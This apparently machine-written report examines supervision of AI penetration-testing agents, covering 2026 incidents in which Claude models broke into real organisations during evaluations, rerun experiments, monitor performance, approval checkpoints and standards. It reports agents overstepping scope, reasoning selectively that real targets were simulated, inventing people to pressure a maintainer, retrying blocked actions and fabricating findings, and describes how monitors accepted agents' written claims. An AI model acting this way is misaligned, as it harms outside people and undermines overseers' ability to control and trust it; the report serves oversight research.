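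That remedy would be dangerous in a penetration test, because an agent that can only give a final answer may report a password it never saw. In a quiz, by contrast, an answer from memory can be correct. The harness should let a hacking agent finish by stating that it has no result.

Any rule that stops runs early will also end some that would have succeeded. In *BAGEN* (2026), ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but had a false-abort rate of 6.6 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for a more cautious Claude Opus model. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on the task. A company paying for a thorough test may prefer to use more tokens rather than miss a serious weakness.

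Some agents have the opposite problem and give up too soon. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on AutoLab, a benchmark of long tasks, agents chose to end 65.6 per cent of runs, after using a median of 32 per cent of the budget. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not their results were still improving. A stricter stopping rule would not help these runs. The evidence test would instead need to keep the agent working while it is still learning something.

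### When to hand over to a person

A person can help most when the agent lacks something that more attempts cannot supply. In the invented log, "access denied" might mean the instructor forgot to give the agent's account permission to read the records. Asking about it after the second refusal could have avoided seven more requests. Handing over to a person also makes sense when another attempt could do damage, such as locking a real user's account, or when the agent triggers a stopping rule again after changing its approach.

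Asking a human for help makes less sense when the agent only needs to wait, or when a few more attempts would cost little and do no harm. A developer can also try a stronger model first. With one OpenRouter setting, the agent receives a message that it is in a loop, runs one turn on a more capable model and then returns to the cheaper one. The stronger model may produce a new idea, but it cannot grant a permission the agent lacks.

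*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent unable to finish its task should report what it has accomplished, explain why it stopped, suggest what would help and save its state so that work can resume. In a hacking run, the agent should also hand over the raw outputs of its failed attempts, because its explanation may contain the mistake that caused the loop. The agent that failed 47 times to recover a password might have asked for a faster computer, and a person who saw only that request could have approved it. If that person had also seen the scrambled password, they might have recognised the other way in.

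## What happens when an agent is wrong about whether its target is real?

An agent that cannot complete a practice exercise by the intended route may look for another, which can lead it to systems outside the exercise. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

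Irregular, an outside testing company, built all four exercises. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, as is common when measuring what a model can do. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The incidents took place in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models did not have to break out of a sealed environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

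### How each model handled the evidence

According to Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and expected its fictional target to install the package. At action 81, it wrote that a security check on the site "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. One reason was that the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

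The package stayed on PyPI for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, which the agent used to enter that company's database. The agent described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

After about 1,800 actions without finding its flag, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs of the exercise, it recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names nearly matched and it could reach the company's website from the practice network. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded users' email addresses, deleted an account and continued until it lost access.

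An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, assumed nearby machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. Several hundred actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

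In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the run, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it entered an outsider's machine, collected login details and read one person's private information. It assumed the machines it found were part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated.

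The four models were therefore wrong about different things. Opus 4.7 was right that its target was real but wrong that it had permission to attack it. Which warnings could have stopped each model depends on what that model was wrong about.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about internet access. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so realism is weak evidence that a target is real. The research model, the newest of the three models, stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign.

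A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, as preliminary findings. The September assessment confirmed both. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify continuing. Recklessness means pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

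The two explanations can both be true, since a properly sealed network would have prevented all four break-ins however the models reasoned. But if false information was the main cause, a model should stop when it gets good evidence that its target is real. Anthropic tested this in several ways.

### The same outputs without the earlier context

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, one at a time and without the earlier context. It did the same for the research model, but only with outputs from the period when that model was debating whether the internet was real.

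| Share of outputs treated as signs of a real system | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent during its run | 1% | 31% |
| By fresh copies without the context | 79% | 66% |

Both models could recognise the evidence. Part of the gap may still be reasonable, because the fresh copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, then sees a sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. The odds are still about 10 to 1 for a simulation, so the agent can sensibly dismiss the sign. Three independent signs of that strength would make the odds about 10 to 1 that the internet is real. The agent can avoid this conclusion only if one explanation, such as an extremely complete replica, accounts for all the signs. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether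 it was in such a replica.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the agent about this. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. The figure was about 15 per cent by action 250 and near zero when the agent published the package. It jumped to about 40 per cent after the harness compacted the history for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text of the run had influenced the answers.

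### Rerunning a trajectory with edited evidence

Anthropic restarted the recorded runs from chosen points to find out whether evidence changed the models' actions as well as their statements. The researchers edited a recent output or instruction and let the model continue. For reruns of several turns, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies. If edited and unedited reruns differ, the edit is the likely cause.

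In reruns, the researchers added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its practice environment stayed at about 45 per cent. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it then searched for a simulated way to publish.

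A reminder of the exercise's scope worked well only when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came last in its prompt, 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40 per cent when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity creates momentum that can override an instruction. Anthropic did not test longer gaps, but an instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

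Opus 4.7 acted less often when it had evidence that access was prohibited. It acted against the real company in 69 per cent of unedited reruns, and in 67 per cent when a registration record showed that the business was several years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of those cases were harmless reading. An operator's note prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The model raised the question of permission itself in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

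The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was partly luck. In reruns starting from the point where it had recognised that the company was real, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

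The research model behaved very differently once the researchers told it that it could end the run without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. It then quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, so a working way to end the run might have prevented that incident too.

These reruns start from trajectories that already contain the original model's decisions, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. AI graders also classified most of the results, so comparisons between edited and unedited reruns are more reliable than any single percentage.

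Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words found such a sign at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated. The tool sometimes produces false translations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

### The British test, where internet access was deliberate

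The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the incident did not involve the misconfiguration that Anthropic had blamed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

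In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. In some runs, a faulty prompt from the Institute made it seem to the agent that no permitted solution existed. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran this attack from a summary the harness had made during compaction. The original summary had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent treated the mistake as established fact in later steps. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

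When asked, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, once it had been given about four clarifications. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked.

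The position of the information may explain why this appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5's original plan. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary that fell further back in the prompt as the agent continued. This explanation would fit the fading effect of the scope reminders, but nobody has tested the two positions with the same wording.

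### How often the behaviour recurs in simulated exercises

Seven runs are too few to estimate how often a model will behave this way, so both organisations built simulated exercises. The only solution to Anthropic's exercises lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

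| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery of malicious code, UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 does worst in both tests, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better. The absolute rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's measure includes more kinds of harm, and an AI auditor adjusted the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. Impossible tasks with unclear permission may be rare in ordinary use, so 31 per cent is not an estimate of how often Opus 5 would attack an outsider in practice.

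The results are also harder to interpret because the test was simulated. In every run of Anthropic's test that led to severe harm, the model had described at least part of its situation as fake, and this time it was right. Some runs may have contained clues, such as messages that read as if an AI had written them. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation is less worrying than one that attacks systems on the real internet because it thinks they are simulated.

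Newer models may also do better because they suspect someone is testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of the UK runs, but newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Some evidence suggests that training contributed. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one its employees found more usable. That version had not been trained on tasks designed to teach boundaries, including impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. In later stress tests, the released model averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. However, it has not found a single cause for the bias, and milder forms of the bias did not become more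 common during training.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

*MIRAGE-Bench* defines hallucination broadly, as any action unfaithful to what an agent observes, and by that definition all four models hallucinated. Under the narrower rule that separates fabrications from misread outputs, Mythos 5 misread what it saw, because the certificates, websites and scanners were in its input and it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

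Calling the error a hallucination also hides its bias towards continuing. Random mistakes should sometimes favour stopping, but Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also used circular arguments, for example that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real outsider, so the maintainer could not be one.

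A false belief cannot fully explain Mythos 5's actions, because better information changed what it wrote much more easily than what it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues' term "motivated reasoning" captures the direction of the errors but suggests a motive that is hard to establish. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though the model did contradict itself under questioning. When it admitted a possible risk of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" is safer because it describes a pattern in the text and does not depend on what the model internally believed. Opus 4.7's main fault was an unexamined assumption about permission.

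### Months without detection

Nobody was watching these runs live. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it acknowledged in August that it had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of evaluation trajectories afterwards. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't begin looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day. At first it could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

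Sampling was unlikely to reveal incidents this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review contained break-ins. If Anthropic had inspected a random 1 per cent of those runs, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

The first review missed the January break-in because it left out a group of trajectories that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for the evaluator METR. A catch rate based on the 141,006 reviewed runs would not have revealed this gap, because the January run was not among them.

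Anthropic then searched about 481 million trajectories. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million trajectories to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but finding known incidents again does not show how many unknown ones the search may have missed.

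The British incident came to light much faster. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and on the morning of 28 July the Institute's general security monitoring, which was not designed to supervise agents, flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but Mythos 5 had already contacted real people.

Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. METR does not appear to have published findings on them by early December 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to the trajectories and to employees for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a company risk assessment, but it is based only on Anthropic's own report.

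### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several automatic monitors. One was built after the incidents to detect agents that probe their test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that it catches these behaviours reliably, which is encouraging but expected, because it was designed with the incidents in mind.

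The filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products would have ended every run almost immediately, because they react to the instructions for the exercise. They therefore cannot be used to supervise a hacking test, since they cannot distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on an outsider.

Two other monitors gave mixed results:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
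|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, an automatic check on commands in Claude Code | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% | Blocks 55% |
| Monitor that reads trajectories afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags the incident | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |

Auto mode's figures are shares of the actions in three recordings, so they don't give a general catch rate. Its instructions allow intended capture-the-flag activity, which may be why it let most of the research model's actions through. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue, which helps only if someone is there to answer.

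The monitor that reads trajectories afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 to 50 per cent.

Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged only passages in which the model had described the harm, and none of the actions or results. A harness could run the monitor on each trajectory with and without the reasoning, and alert a person if it flagged either version. This would have caught all three incidents but would probably have raised more false alarms, and Anthropic has not reported testing it.

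## At which points are people put back into the loop?

An alarm helps only if someone is there to respond, and nobody was watching when the Claude models broke into real systems. Developers and testing firms can involve a person at eight points, from the contract to a review after the run. The times in the table are rough estimates for a modest penetration test.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | Errors visible there | What can still be undone | Time |
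|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting scope and permission | Contract, list of targets, rules | Wrong targets, missing permission | Everything, since the agent has not started | Hours |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Unsuitable methods, steps outside the scope | Everything in the plan | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Approving one action (permission prompt) | One command, perhaps with the agent's reason | A dangerous command, a wrong target | That action, but none of the earlier ones | Seconds to minutes, many times over |
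| Approving a more serious phase | A summary of results and a request to go further | False successes and invented credentials, if the person checks the evidence | The next phase, but not the effects of the last one | Minutes to half an hour |
| Answering the agent's question | The question and whatever context the agent gives | Gaps the agent has noticed | Whatever depends on the answer | Minutes, plus the agent's wait |
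| Taking over a stalled run | Recent outputs and the live target | Repeated-action loops, false beliefs about the target | The rest of the run, but not the time lost | Half an hour or more |
| Validating a finding | The claim, its evidence and the target | Fabricated results, overstated findings | The claim, before the client acts on it | Minutes to hours per finding |
| Reviewing the record | The full trajectory | Any error that left a trace | Leftover changes, such as open accounts | Hours |

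Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. A harness can restore an earlier copy of the agent's notes, but an account the agent deleted on the target stays deleted. Wang and colleagues, who examined the 95 failed runs described earlier, warn that a restored agent may also repeat actions such as payments. Many harnesses keep no record of the agent's effects on outside systems.

Checking scope and plans before a run takes little effort, but many errors begin later. In the 95 runs, 13 errors began while setting the task's scope and permissions, 24 during planning and 34 while carrying out an action. Even a perfect review before the run could have caught at most 37 of the 95 (39 per cent), and probably fewer, because agents also change their plans during a run. Few of these tasks resembled hacking, so the shares may differ in a penetration test.

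A person who approves a plan can authorise dozens of actions at once. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, treats plan approval as a higher level of autonomy than approval of each action. Approving the plan saves time, but the reviewer has to trust the agent to keep to it.

The harness also affects what a person can see. AWS advises developers to show an approver a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the run. The approver also needs the raw outputs, because the agent's reasoning can mislead. For example, a monitor was misled when it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated.

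The agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. A harness that involved a person only when Opus 4.7 asked about permission, for example, would almost never have involved one.

After taking over a run, a person needs a way to give control back to the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken stretch in which the person acts instead of the agent, and the "handback rate" as the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work. In a hacking run, the person should correct the agent's notes before handing back control, or the agent may resume with the false claim that caused the stall.

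### What testing standards require

Penetration testers needed approval to start work long before they used AI agents. The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority is a typical example. It requires an approved plan covering the test's systems, dates and methods, and written rules of engagement, which are the agreed limits on what testers may do.

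Two new standards cover AI agents specifically. One is the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance. It requires a human decision before any irreversible action, and approval gates at the lower two of its four levels of autonomy. An operator must be able to pause, redirect or stop the agent, and the system must default to safe behaviour if nobody decides in time. The agent must also consult a person when it is unsure whether a target is in scope.

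The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (4 November 2026) requires written authorisation for every test but does not require anyone to approve individual actions. One of its classes covers agents that work without human help until the client reviews the results. Its safety requirements become stricter as human participation falls. The client must be able to stop the test through a channel outside the agent's control, and the agent must halt within a time fixed in advance. If monitoring fails, the agent must suspend the attack until somebody restores the monitoring.

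The Cloud Security Alliance's documents differ on whether an agent may attack without human approval. Its stricter guidance rules out fully autonomous penetration testing systems and calls for human approval of ambiguous or high-risk actions.

It is too early to tell how well either new standard works. Nobody can issue an APAS certificate yet, because the documents that define the evaluation procedures are still unpublished. The four people credited as APAS's lead authors and contributors all work for one company, Terra Security. The OWASP standard is at version 0.1.0. According to OWASP's *APTS* project page, there is no certification body and companies may assess themselves.

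### One test from contract to report

Suppose an online retailer hires a firm to test its shop and the order database behind it. The firm's agent will work for 12 hours while one tester supervises it. The case and its times are invented, but several of the steps follow APAS.

The retailer and the firm spend three hours on scope and permission. They record who authorises the test, its legal basis, and the systems and hours it covers. They also record emergency contacts, the addresses the agent will connect from, and whether the retailer's security staff know about the test. The tester notices that one address on the target list belongs to a payment company that has not given permission, and removes it.

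Next, the tester spends 20 minutes reviewing the agent's plan and moves a burst of heavy traffic from midday to night. The plan wrongly assumes that the shop runs an old version of its software, but nothing in the plan shows the error.

During the run, the harness pauses for approval before any action that would change data. The tester answers 12 prompts, spending about a minute on each. One action would alter a real customer's order, so the tester tells the agent to use a test account instead.

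After four hours, the agent reports that it has an administrator login and asks to move on to the database. Its summary is convincing, but the raw output of the login attempt shows the tester that the server rejected the password. The tester refuses the request and removes the false login from the agent's notes, which takes 30 minutes in all. The failed logins have already set off an alarm, and the retailer's emergency contact has to tell the security staff that the test caused it.

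The agent later finds a server that carries the retailer's name but is not on the target list, and asks the tester for permission to attack it. The tester spends five minutes calling the retailer, learns that the server belongs to a supplier, and tells the agent to leave it alone. An agent that assumed it had permission would not have asked, and only a technical block could have stopped it in time.

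The run then stalls at a page that requires a code sent by text message. After five attempts without new evidence, the harness stops the agent and calls the tester. The tester enters the code, deletes a note describing the page as broken, and hands back control. The takeover lasts 45 minutes. Under APAS, the firm must disclose this help and distinguish administrative help, such as entering a code, from help with the attack itself.

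The agent submits six findings. A second tester spends 40 minutes on each, trying to reproduce it from the recorded steps without relying on the agent's account. Four hold up, one is real but overstated, and one is fabricated.

Finally, the first tester spends three hours working on the record. The agent created an account in the shop and never removed it, so the tester closes it and adds it to the list of leftover access that APAS requires. The draft report also describes the refunds page as tested, although the agent only opened it once. The tester corrects this before the report goes to the client.

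People worked for almost 12 hours, but only 92 minutes of that was during the run. A count of minutes spent on approvals, like the one Anthropic gave for the GTG-1002 attacks, can therefore leave out most of the human work.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed usage data come from coding rather than hacking. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can also let the agent approve everything automatically.

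Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, tracks how this changes with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

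Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but both figures are averages over all sessions, so the extra interruptions may have come in sessions where people were still approving actions one by one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. They may also have differed from other users from the start, since the approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. The Decoder read the same study less favourably, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

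Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching an error. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 per cent they already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reasons were:

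- to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent)
- to clarify a vague request (13 per cent)
- to request missing credentials or access (12 per cent)
- to get approval before acting (11 per cent)

Requests for credentials matter in penetration tests because an agent without a login might otherwise guess or invent one. The figures rely on Claude's own classifications and do not show whether Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary.

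People seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. In requests from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks, such as finding unknown software flaws. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

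Companies that deploy agents in their own operations often allow them only a few steps at a time. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed developers between July and October 2025. Of the 60 deployed or pilot systems for which developers answered this question, 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. The 68 per cent figure has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way from sampling error alone. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

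The same ten-step limit would be hard to apply to a hacking agent. If the agent acted every ten seconds, it would pause 36 times an hour, or 576 times in a 16-hour run like that of ARTEMIS. Most of the systems Pan and colleagues studied in depth did narrower work. In 16 of 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, as in an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers.

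### The argument over supervising by exception

Supervising by exception means letting an agent work without approvals and stepping in only when something unusual happens. Anthropic supports a version of this, in which people monitor the agent and can intervene when it matters. It argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The Authority Gap*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, recommends that people audit the limits on an agent instead of its individual transactions. It says that a strategy that depends on someone spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log has already failed.

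The case for this approach depends on how far a reviewer's attention can stretch. As the GTG-1002 attacks illustrate, someone who reviews every action in a long run may have less than two seconds for each. If rules pick out one action in a hundred, the same reviewing time allows up to about three minutes for each. The overall catch rate is then:

overall catch rate = share of errors the rules pick out × share of those the reviewer catches

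If the rules flag 60 per cent of the errors and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those, the overall catch rate is 48 per cent. A reviewer who spread the same time over every action would probably catch fewer. But if the rules flag only 10 per cent of the errors, even a perfect reviewer can catch no more than 10 per cent.

Data from Anthropic's staff offer some evidence that people can intervene less without the work getting worse. Between August and December 2025, their interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, and neither figure measures how many errors people missed.

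The opposing argument is that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August, summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A user has to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's actions, which arrive faster than anyone can review them.
2. Repeated prompts tire the user, who starts approving out of habit or relying on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.
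3. As the agent does more of the work, the user loses both practice at the task and awareness of its current state. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens review further.

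The evidence is stronger for the first two steps than for the last two. Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiments. Their evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from research into other kinds of automation, studies of people writing with chatbots, and developers' own accounts. They present the training loop as a possibility and cite no case of it happening.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. That makes supervision harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could equally reflect adaptation or harder tasks.

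The two sides agree that people should not have to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act alone, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. The two sides disagree about whether someone who seldom has to act can stay alert enough to act well. To keep reviewers alert, Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, task rotation, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. These measures take time, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance.

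Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Penetration testing is only partly this easy to check. A tester can try a reported password in seconds but can't confirm as quickly that an agent examined every page it listed.

Supervising by exception is weakest against errors that look like success, such as an invented password, because they raise no alarm. A person therefore has to check some results that look normal. Pan and colleagues describe teams that use a second model to give each answer a confidence score. Experts then review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

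Checking a random sample is better at revealing that there are false findings than at removing them. Suppose an agent reports 400 findings with high confidence, 20 of them false, and people check 40 at random. They have almost a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one false finding, but on average they will catch only 2 of the 20.

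## How often do people stop a dangerous command at an approval prompt?

When Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, people stopped it about one time in seven. An automatic check stopped about nine in ten of the same commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reported these results and announced that new sessions on several plans would start with the check on in place of most prompts.

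### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

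The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Auto mode, the automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 per cent). Sampling error alone would put the true figures at about 12 to 16 per cent for people and 87 to 91 per cent for the check. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction:

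| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed about the same. A hacking agent that acted every ten seconds and asked about every action would reach 50 prompts in under nine minutes.

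Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Someone who approves everything quickly may get through more prompts, which would make the late group look worse even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show each planted command or how many testers were in the late group.

### What a person adds to the check

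If either a tester's refusal or the check's block were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 per cent. The check alone would have stopped 89.0 per cent, so the human prompt adds about half a percentage point.

Testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5 per cent). If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some of the commands that both missed may have had no obvious signs of danger.

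The 89.6 per cent figure assumes that people would behave the same way with the check running. They might pay more attention if it removed most of the prompts, or less if they assumed it had already blocked anything dangerous. The figure also assumes that nobody can overrule a block. If the harness ran the check first and then let a person overrule any block, and that person decided as the testers did, it would stop only the 137 commands that both the check and the testers refused, or 13.0 per cent.

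### Why people approve

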